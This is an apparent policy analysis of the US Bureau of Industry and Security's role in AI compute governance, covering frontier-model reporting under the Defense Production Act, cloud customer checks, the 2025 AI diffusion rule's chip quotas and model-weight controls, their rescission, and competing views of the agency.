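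The faster link requirement would have excluded clusters with links too slow for the largest training runs. H100 systems commonly use links of 400 gigabits per second, so they would still have counted. Removing the single-site condition mattered more, because a company could otherwise have split its chips between neighboring buildings and argued that it had two smaller clusters. The proposed text still used the term "data center networking" and left unclear whether a fast cable between two distant sites would qualify.

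BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, a strangely wide range for an agency that had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. It may have kept the range wide to avoid revealing what the companies had said, or it may have been unsure how to count clusters under the new definition. BIS expected the reports to take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two weeks of one person's work per quarter. Even if the true burden were several times higher, it would have been tiny compared with the cost of a cluster with 100,000 processors.

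### Foreign customers of American clouds

The DPA reports would not have covered a foreign developer that rented computing power from an American company. The order dealt with these customers in a separate part of section 4.2, on infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning cloud-based processing, storage or networking on which customers run software of their choice.

On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. Biden's order extended the effort to foreign companies that resell American cloud services and to the training of large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024). BIS published a proposed rule in January 2024, within days of sending out the DPA survey.

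Under the proposal, each provider would have had to set up a customer identification program to check who its foreign customers were, and report to Commerce on how it worked. Its foreign resellers would have had to do the same. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, providers and resellers would have had one year to build these programs. The order called for resellers to keep customers' names, addresses, payment sources, telephone numbers, email addresses and the internet addresses they used, with the date and time of each use.

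Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that willful blindness would have counted as knowledge, a standard familiar to companies that already screen customers under export rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the definition of such models could capture every sufficiently large model, since BIS had left the technical parameters for Commerce to publish later.

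Under the order, a foreign reseller of American cloud services would check a developer's identity and report any covered training run to its American provider, which would pass the report to Commerce. The order's provisional definition covered only models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained on a cluster that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. If a developer in Jakarta rented 10,000 H100s for a year from a reseller in Singapore, its training run would not have counted, because the cluster would have only a tenth of the required speed. Splitting the work between two providers would make the run even harder to notice.

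Biden based the cloud provisions on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during an emergency, rather than on the DPA. He told Congress, in a message published as *House Document 118-75*, that the provisions responded to the national emergency over malicious cyber activity. The emergency law gave the cloud proposal a power that the DPA reports lacked. Miller & Chevalier describe "special measures" that would have let the government prohibit or limit access to American cloud services for a foreign person with a pattern of misusing them, or for a country where such misuse was common.

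### Objections to the reports

Computing power is a poor proxy for a model's danger, and it gets worse with time. As methods improve, companies need less computing power to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. It also covers more companies whose models are ordinary for their time.

Companies could also stay just below the threshold. Morrison Foerster expected some to do so, as Nvidia had done with the chips it designed for the Chinese market. But a chip designer can sell a slightly weaker chip for years, whereas an AI developer that stayed below 10²⁶ operations would give up building larger models as its rivals moved ahead. Companies could more easily exploit the way the rule counted operations. BIS defined training to include both the main run and later fine-tuning, but it did not say whether companies should add up the operations from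 each stage.

A computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers to question, because officials can apply it before training starts. Requiring a report on a harmless model would have given its developer a few weeks of unnecessary paperwork. The same mistake in a licensing system could delay or block a product, so BIS would need much stronger evidence for the thresholds if it used them to refuse permission.

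In October 2024 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a group that opposes much federal regulation, asked BIS to withdraw its proposal. It called the reporting rule an abuse of the DPA, a Korean War-era law, and warned that the rule would burden developers and endanger their proprietary information. The foundation had already sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records about the decision to use emergency powers, filing on the day BIS issued its survey, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). Because the suit sought only records, it could not settle whether the survey was lawful.

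The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, pointed out that concerns about discrimination and lost jobs also drove the order. Those subjects have little to do with the DPA's definition of national defense, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and similar programs. But the reporting under section 4.2 mostly concerned weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the security of model weights, which are much more closely tied to defense.

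BIS argued that military suppliers were starting to build AI into aircraft, sensors and cybersecurity products, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS had little choice but to justify the reports on defense grounds, because its authority to require them came from the Defense Production Act (DPA).

The argument is convincing for a survey like the one in January 2024, since Section 705 refers to industry studies, which BIS had been doing for years. Permanent quarterly reporting is harder to describe as a study, although the section's words "by regulation" help BIS. The DPA would be a much weaker basis for ordering a company to run a test or delay a release, because the survey power is for obtaining information. Congress also has to keep renewing the DPA, which Morrison Foerster says it has done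 53 times, so any system built on the act could end if it lapses.

Lawyers who want more oversight also see these limits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* ranks the DPA among the most promising existing powers, but says a robust system to track and license frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, considered three laws the president might use to order AI companies to submit models for vetting and quickly dismissed two, leaving only the DPA.

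Other critics thought the reports would include too little. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked BIS to create a voluntary reporting channel for company employees and third parties, and to involve outside evaluators and civil society groups. Under BIS's proposal, only the company would have reported, and it would have chosen its own tests and described its own results. An engineer who thought the company had omitted an alarming test would have had no special channel for telling BIS.

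BIS could go further. Its list of questions was only a minimum, it could ask for clarification, and section 705 gave it the power to inspect premises and take testimony under oath. But the proposal set out only notices, questions and deadlines, and BIS did not have staff who could repeat a company's tests. The AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, was supposed to provide that expertise, and it had testing agreements with two developers by October 2024. If BIS had accepted reports from employees, it would also have had to sort useful warnings from mistakes and personal grievances, though other regulators routinely do this.

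Security is a better argument against collecting more information, because details of how companies protect their model weights would help anyone trying to steal the weights. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it, but it also proposed that companies send their notices by email.

### What happened after the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through a broader order that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14148. Three days later he told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his new AI policy.

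BIS had not finalized the rule requiring quarterly reports, and the reports never began. In November 2024, the copy of the proposal in AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policies, was still marked as not final (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, but a proposed rule is not binding, and this one took most of its content from an order no longer in effect.

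The Defense Production Act remained in force after the executive order was revoked, so BIS could still have surveyed AI developers as part of its ordinary work on the defense industry. The 2024 survey had depended more on Biden wanting the answers than on any special legal power he created.

The public also doesn't know what happened to the answers BIS had already collected. They are probably still in government files, because federal records law generally prevents agencies from destroying files without authorization. The DPA's confidentiality rules should still protect the companies, since those rules do not depend on Biden's order. The answers would have quickly become less useful for policy, because they described models, clusters and plans from 2024.

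The cloud proposal had a better chance of surviving because its customer checks were also based on Trump's 2021 order. It was still not final in March 2025, the date of AGORA's copy, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024). When BIS limited some remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, it used its export-control powers instead.

In June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review is voluntary and focuses on cyber abilities. The service lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST among the bodies with roles in the order, but not BIS. It warns that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. A DPA survey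 would have had less of this problem because companies had to answer it.

In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Biden's order did not specifically require this. Its reports covered the size of training runs, the security of weights and the results of tests, and a company could have completed them without saying how much of its research its own models were doing.

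## The AI diffusion rule of January 2025

The frontier-AI reports would have given BIS information but no power to refuse anything. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule under which it would decide how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, which companies could run large data centers there, and where developers could keep copies of their most capable models. The rule gave BIS a wider role in AI than any measure before or since. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how restrictions on China and a few other countries had become a system that governed who could import chips, how many, and where they could use them.

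BIS called the regulation the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which became known as the diffusion rule. It took effect immediately as an interim final rule, but BIS gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026, to meet the main security conditions. The rule drew on an October 2024 experiment in which BIS began approving data center operators abroad in advance, so that they could receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

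### Who could buy how many chips

BIS first required a license to send data center chips in the H100's class, or servers containing them, to any country. A wider foreign direct product rule covered chips made abroad. BIS then wrote exceptions that varied by country, buyer and quantity.

Eighteen allies and partners received the most generous treatment: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies headquartered in these places could buy chips for use there without a license if they certified that, without permission from BIS, they would not transfer the chips to firms based elsewhere or rent them to such firms for training the most powerful models. The German branch of an Indian company, for example, did not qualify, because BIS also considered where the parent company was based.

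BIS kept the presumption of denial for China and the rest of Country Group D:5. That left a large middle group of about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The group included India, Switzerland, Israel and the 17 EU members not on the list, such as Poland.

A Polish company that wanted a small order of H100s in 2026 could have used the rule's low-volume exception, which let any one buyer receive chips with a total TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a license. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was roughly 1,700 chips. The buyer had to sign a certificate, and BIS counted all subsidiaries of one parent as a single buyer so that a company could not multiply its allowance by setting up new firms.

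For 10,000 chips the seller would have needed a license, and the answer would have depended on what other Polish buyers had already received. BIS set each middle-group country an allocation for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per H100 = 50,000 H100s

BIS would have presumed approval until it had licensed Poland's full allocation of computing power, and then refused further applications. Because it counted licenses as it granted them, early applicants could have used up the allocation before later ones applied. BIS required a purchase order with each application, which would have made it harder to reserve chips without a real sale. The Polish government could have raised the allocation by up to 100 percent by giving Washington assurances.

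A company planning something much larger could have applied to become a "national validated end user", a trusted operator for one country. BIS gave each such company its own limit, which was set to rise every quarter until 2027 and did not count against the country's allocation.

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100 equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
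| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation with the largest increase for government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National trusted operator, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National trusted operator, per country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The country allocation was therefore a much looser cap than it sounds. With two approved national operators, Poland could have had 640,000 H100 equivalents in 2027 on top of its 50,000. A country with only its 50,000 chips could still have done frontier training, since at 40 percent of peak speed they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The allocation mainly pushed large projects into the trusted-operator program, where BIS could attach conditions. It was also oddly blunt, since India and Malta got the same number of chips.

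American and allied companies could seek a "universal" authorization to build data centers almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Holders had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the 18 favored places, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company with a million H100s could have placed 250,000 of them in the middle group, spread over at least four countries because no single country could have more than 70,000.

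### Trusted operators and their security

The conditions for trusted operators ran to 19 numbered paragraphs and covered much more than keeping chips from China. Operators had to meet the US government's security standard for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an accredited outside assessor certify this every year. Their server rooms could have no windows, and they needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. They had to vet staff for past work with Chinese government bodies, remove advanced Chinese AI chips from their supply chains, and account to BIS twice a year for the chips at each site. National operators also had to show they could prove that the chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

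BIS also made operators responsible for ensuring that no one used the equipment for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses. Operators needed permission to train the most powerful closed models in a middle-group country or for a company based in one.

### The control on model weights

Earlier chip rules did not cover trained models. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes the diffusion rule's controls on model weights as the first ever. BIS created a classification for them, 4E091, which at first covered models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting order. BIS exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the controls applied only to closed models. A license requirement would have done little to stop open-weight models from spreading.

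BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, even above 10²⁶ operations. The idea is sensible, since a foreign buyer gains little from a controlled model if it can download a better one. The regulatory text (BIS 2025) set the threshold at the number of operations needed to match the most advanced published model on widely used benchmarks. This is hard to apply because no one can look that number up, it falls as training methods improve, and benchmarks rank models differently. The exemption was not limited to American open models, so a Chinese release could have removed controls on American weights.

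To reach models trained abroad, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which it had used on Taiwanese chips, to model weights. It treated a data center with controlled American chips as a plant and the weights as its product. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough closed model on H100s in São Paulo would have needed a license to send the weights to Argentina.

BIS presumed that it would deny licenses to send weights to companies based outside the favored group. American and allied developers could store their own weights in most of the world without a license if the site met the security conditions. One condition was meant to prevent slow theft through the interfaces people use to access a model. If an interface sent out enough data for someone to copy the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions. For one terabyte of weights,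 the threshold was about 64 kilobytes per second. Everyone could still use models over the internet. An Indonesian business, for example, could keep sending questions to an American model, but the developer could not sell it a copy.

The rule also brought back part of the cloud policy that Commerce had left unfinished. BIS warned cloud companies that training a controlled model for a customer based outside the favored group was a red flag, and that providers who ignored it could be aiding an illegal export.

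### New work for BIS

The agency would have had to take on at least six jobs, some much more familiar than others.

- **Allocating chips among countries.** BIS would have counted licensed computing power for each country, told the public when an allocation ran out, and reviewed allocations each year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense. The earlier chip rules set limits on products and buyers, and none gave a whole country a quota.
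- **Vetting operators.** BIS already approved trusted buyers in China and India under an older program, and its analysts had long checked owners and customers. Judging a company's human rights record and staff screening went well beyond that.
- **Judging security.** Outside assessors would have done the routine inspections, but BIS would have had to decide whether a foreign data center protected chips and weights well enough. This was mostly new.
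- **Comparing AI models.** A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model fell below the moving floor set by open models. BIS would then have needed a view on benchmarks and training efficiency, and nothing in its work on chips had required one.
- **Updating thresholds.** BIS had done this for chips since 2022 and knew how quickly a number goes out of date. It had no such experience with models.
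- **Obtaining promises from governments.** BIS had worked with other countries on common controls. Here, the United States would have offered more chips in return for assurances, so technical staff would have been preparing the terms of diplomatic deals.

BIS would have done all this on top of its existing work. It could already measure and track computing power, which was the main skill the quotas required. It was much less prepared to judge whether one model was as capable as another.

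### The arguments over the rule

The Biden administration gave two main reasons for the rule. The first was that Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors technological competition with China, presents the rule as the latest of several revisions prompted by smuggling and front companies. The second was where AI would be developed. In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS warned that more capable models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, mount cyberattacks and carry out mass surveillance.

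Supporters also thought the quotas would give Washington bargaining power. A middle-group country that wanted more than its allocation would have had a reason to raise its security standards and drop Chinese equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation argued that the program for trusted operators would make American and allied companies the preferred builders of data centers abroad. Some AI companies publicly backed the rule, according to Mondaq.

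Nvidia attacked the rule on the day of its release. Ned Finkle, the company's vice president for government affairs, called it a "200+ page regulatory morass" and said officials had drafted it in secret. He argued that it would weaken American competitiveness and do nothing for security, because it controlled technology already found in gaming computers. The claim about gaming computers was misleading, because BIS kept a license exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers in every country outside the embargoed group. The complaint about secrecy has more merit. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) calls the rule the product of a broad process among government agencies, but companies saw no proposed version to comment on. BIS defended the long delay before compliance by saying it gave companies time to study the rule and respond.

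Cloud companies worried about their reputation as suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they could not necessarily count on America for AI (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). Chipmakers and some of the affected countries said that buyers might turn to China. That risk depended on how many good chips China could spare for export. It was more serious for the following decade than for 2025, since a government planning its data centers might choose a Chinese supplier early to avoid depending on an American quota.

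The restrictions extended to close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). The European Commission objected to some member states being downgraded to "second-tier status" and said that the EU was no security risk to the United States. The Diplomat (2025) argued that the rule implied a two-tiered world order and might have the opposite of its intended effect.

These objections affect the two reasons for the rule differently. A ceiling on Switzerland is hard to justify as a way to stop chips from reaching China, unless officials thought that Swiss buyers were likely to pass chips on. It makes more sense if the aim was to keep the largest training runs in a small group of countries, since that means limiting every country outside the group, including friendly ones. But then the rule restricted partners who had done nothing wrong, and BIS needed to persuade them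 that the concentration was good for them too. BIS mostly talked about diversion and misuse, which left countries like Poland wondering what they were suspected of.

### Non-enforcement and the May 2025 guidance

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and issue a replacement, and that it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries. That week President Trump was visiting the Middle East, where American companies were seeking AI deals with governments in the rule's middle group.

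BIS published three guidance documents the same day. One warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend processors, anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. The warning relied on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids dealing in an item while knowing that an export violation has occurred in connection with it. Because BIS thought these chips had probably been made in violation of its rules, a company that bought or used one risked a penalty.

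Another document told suppliers and cloud companies when the use of American chips to train or run Chinese AI models might require a license. The last described how smugglers divert chips and how sellers can protect their supply chains. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the guidance was not regulation but could lead to license requirements for AI-related deals. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), from another law firm, describes the change as a move from broad licensing to narrower enforcement that relied more on companies monitoring themselves.

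The guidance kept the part of the policy aimed at China and dropped the attempt to ration chips to other countries. It was also hard to reconcile with the argument that American limits would drive countries to Chinese suppliers, because BIS had just told those countries that using the best-known Chinese alternative might be illegal.

### Eighteen months without a replacement

The 2023 license requirements still applied in the meantime, and the administration negotiated some large sales individually. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly had to invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar they put into AI infrastructure at home to get chips from Nvidia and Cerebras.

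In late February 2026, BIS sent a draft replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House office that reviews regulations. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, says the draft sorted sales by the size of the project. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would get faster approval. Medium-sized buyers would need clearance before applying for a license and would have to admit American inspectors. For 200,000 chips or more in one country under one owner, the buyer's government would have to give security assurances and the operator would have to invest in American AI infrastructure. The draft kept some of the diffusion rule's main methods, including quantity tiers, inspections and agreements between governments, and added an investment requirement.

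BIS withdrew its AI Action Plan rule on March 13. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS had submitted it as a final rule, but an American official told Reuters that it had never got past an early draft.

BIS had still not repealed the diffusion rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, the congressional watchdog, whether the May announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress a fast way to reject them. Commerce replied that it had only begun a process and had made no final decision.

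GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, accepted this for the planned rescission, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out. But it found that the policy of not enforcing the rule was final, applied to everyone, and changed what companies had to do, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. GAO also confirmed that the diffusion rule was still legally in force. A seller therefore still needed a license to ship 5,000 H100s to Poland, although BIS had told its agents to ignore the requirement. Pillsbury, a law firm, said that this left companies to make their own judgments about risk. The nonenforcement policy also protected them less than a repeal would have, because an agency can change an enforcement policy more easily than it can restore a repealed rule.

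BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in the interim final rule on remote access, ending the worldwide license requirement, the country allocations and the control on model weights. BIS replaced them with the license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, a list it can extend. It also set a limit of 12 million TPP on the computing power a foreign data center may supply to Chinese companies without a license. WilmerHale notes that this is less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let a buyer import each year under the low-volume exception.

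## Five views of the agency as a home for compute governance

BIS had a smaller role in AI at the end of November 2026 than the one it took on in January 2025. Five competing views of the agency offer explanations for this change, and each suggests a different remedy. They are hard to compare because the people who hold them often have different jobs for the agency in mind. The members of Congress who argue about BIS mostly want to keep advanced chips out of China. People who worry about dangerous models also want someone to monitor what American companies train in the United States.

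### The right agency, short of money

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) thinks BIS is the right agency and needs a much larger budget. In a letter dated April 22, 2026, its president, Brad Carson, asked the congressional committees that set federal spending to approve the increase President Trump had requested. He argued that AI had widened the bureau's mandate, since its staff must now devise new kinds of controls, follow a fast-changing technology and chase well-funded smugglers. Carson credited the existing controls with hampering China's access to AI hardware, but thought closing the remaining gaps would take more officers and newer computer systems.

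In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Under Secretary Kessler (2026) made the same case to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14. He said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The budget he was defending would have little more than doubled its positions, so by his own account BIS would have remained far too small even with full funding.

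Analysts said this before either man wrote to Congress. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Axios (2022) that the bureau's workload had grown massively within three to five years. Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, told a House subcommittee in May 2023 that the agency needed at least twice its budget, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* calls BIS "critically understaffed". These supporters disagree somewhat about what to buy. Kessler mainly wants agents, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security* puts better technology first because agents work with what amounts to Google searches and giant spreadsheets.

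Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is one of the weaker reasons for hiring them. The largest penalties have come from established companies such as Seagate, and a front company that smuggles servers may have little money to collect. Agents expected to cover their salaries with fines would therefore have a reason not to pursue smugglers.

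All of these people assume that BIS falls short because it has too few staff and poor tools. Congress could test this by paying for more staff and better tools. If, a few years later, licenses still took as long and agents still ignored good leads, lack of money would be a poor explanation. Proof that senior officials had held up work their staff were ready to finish would weaken the assumption sooner.

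### A suitable agency that needs a new statute

Other lawmakers and lawyers would keep compute governance at BIS but doubt that the agency's current powers cover it. ECRA is written in terms of items, not rented computing power, so in 2025 Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities BIS can control under ECRA.

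Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said on July 29, 2025, that a government unwilling to control chips would need to control data centers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China* (2025). Commerce had by then agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and Hawley was working on a bill.

This view has support from lawyers. WilmerHale has raised doubts about the November 2026 rule, and the Institute for Law & AI has argued for new legislation. A clear statute would also last longer than a broad reading of an old one, because a future under secretary could abandon that reading.

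Two members of Congress see less need for a new law, at least for rented chips. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the remote access rule on November 16, 2026, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told Lutnick in a letter that month that Congress had already given his department clear authority.

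If BIS can enforce the rule against large cloud companies, and the rule survives any legal challenge, Lawler's bill will look less urgent. But neither the rule nor the bill deals with who may oversee a model that an American company trains in Texas.

### Outmatched by the chipmakers, or too close to them

Cantwell argues that Commerce has the power to stop chips from reaching China and has chosen not to use it. Her letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), focuses on Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that US authorities have investigated over suspected chip diversion. She wrote that Commerce had resisted other departments that wanted to restrict the company and, citing press reports, that Commerce had suspended its investigation after hearing from Nvidia's general counsel. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no authority has found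 that it broke the rules, according to the Reuters report in Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action on China's access*. Cantwell also objected to the government's 25 percent fee on certain Nvidia chips sold to China, which she thinks gives the government a financial reason to approve exports.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, increase his company's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang told the committee he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, but said the company had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

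Critics in both parties hold versions of this view. After the Super Micro indictment in March 2026, Warren and Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote that BIS could no longer base licenses on assurances from executives with a financial stake in the outcome (Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider* (2026)). In July 2025, more than 20 former national security officials urged Commerce to reverse its decision on the H20, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025).

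Critics often confuse two charges that call for different remedies. One is that the agency wants to enforce its rules but knows less than Nvidia about the chips, the customers and the market, in which case more engineers and better data would help. The other is that officials are too close to the company and choose not to act even though they could, in which case extra staff would make little difference. In a July 29, 2026 letter to Lutnick and Kessler (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren addressed both possibilities by asking whether a loss of staff had slowed licensing and whether Kessler was reviewing applications personally.

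Commerce may also have acted for reasons that have little to do with chipmakers. Reuters reported that the department had stopped adding Chinese companies to the Entity List for fear of raising tensions with Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump's commerce chief Lutnick criticised over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. If records showed that the White House had ordered the freeze as part of its trade diplomacy, or that investigators had paused the Megaspeed case on its merits, the charge of closeness to Nvidia would be much weaker. Lutnick has agreed to a sworn interview with the Senate Banking Committee on December 17, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Aide Lutnick Skips Public Hearing, Agrees To Testify Under Oath*.

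### Controls that cost American firms their markets

Nvidia thinks BIS has tried to control too much, and in January 2025 it called the diffusion rule "unprecedented and misguided" (Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025)). On December 1, 2026, Huang told House lawmakers that limits on American suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow, develop competing standards and then extend Chinese influence abroad (The Business Times' *'I take full responsibility'*). He compared this with 5G, where he thinks the United States mistakenly ceded leadership to China.

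Huang accepted that the government should forbid some sales and that national security must set the boundaries. He also argued that Washington has more say over who gets the best technology when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American products. That influence depends on the government being able to refuse a sale, so Huang's approach would still require an agency like BIS, though he would have it refuse less often.

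Other critics want to remove the controls from advanced chips altogether. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes their hope that Chinese companies would come to depend more on American suppliers. It also presents the counterargument that such sales could fill gaps in China's own chip supply, and notes that Beijing already pursues self-reliance. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, also saw overreach in the frontier-AI reporting that BIS proposed in 2024. Her *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* warned that the computing thresholds could burden open-source projects.

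Much of Huang's case depends on what Chinese buyers would do if they could freely buy American chips. If Beijing would steer them to Huawei anyway, the controls reduce Nvidia's sales somewhat but do little to help Huawei. If the buyers would have stayed with Nvidia, Huang is right that the controls brought Huawei customers. His argument would also be weaker if Huawei could not make enough good chips to supply China and compete abroad, even with a protected market.

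### A safety task in an agency built for denial

The view that BIS is the wrong place for AI safety starts from criticism of the AI race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that even talking about AI development as a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make international cooperation harder. They wrote four years before the chip rules and did not discuss BIS, but their argument applies to the agency.

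Export-control officers ask who will receive a technology and whether the recipient is an adversary. Safety officials have to ask what a model can do and whether its developer can control it, and those questions matter just as much when the developer is in California. Officials trained to think about adversaries may take an interest in an American model only when China might steal it. They may also see any delay at an American company as helping China, even when the delay would allow more testing. On this view, the government should give responsibility for safety to people who can count a cancelled or postponed model as a success.

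Officials' public language fits part of this description. At a July 2026 hearing whose title referred to an AI arms race, Kessler described his mission as safeguarding the "crown jewels" of the American economy. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by saying that the race to control machine intelligence would have a winner. Neither man's prepared remarks addressed the danger that an American company might build an unsafe model.

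But both were speaking after President Trump had revoked the order that gave BIS its safety work, and the agency behaved differently before that. Its 2024 survey asked American developers about their safety tests. A critic would have good reason to reconsider if the secret answers showed that BIS had acted on an alarming result from an American laboratory, or if the chip controls had given American companies enough of a lead to slow down and they had used the time for safety.

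### Where the views part

Behind these arguments are five points of dispute: capacity, law, information, who decides, and purpose.

Carson and Kessler expect a larger BIS to do the job well, while Warren suspects that different leaders would have achieved more with the staff available. Whether BIS has enough capacity also depends on the job. Kessler requested more engineers to support enforcement cases, and people hired for that may not be able to evaluate an AI model.

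The legal dispute is over what BIS's existing powers cover. Cantwell considers ECRA sufficient to protect American chips, whereas Lawler wants Congress to mention remote access explicitly. Domestic training of AI models raises a separate question, because BIS collected its 2024 reports under the Defense Production Act, not ECRA.

Almost everyone agrees that BIS needs better information, but they differ over where it should come from. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said in June 2025 that the agency could use more data on controlled goods leaving third countries (Export Compliance Daily, *Former Official*, 2025). In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told senators that no company could stop smuggling alone, offered to share information with the government, and described Nvidia's technology for detecting diverted chips. Banks and Warren are wary of relying on the word of chip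 sellers.

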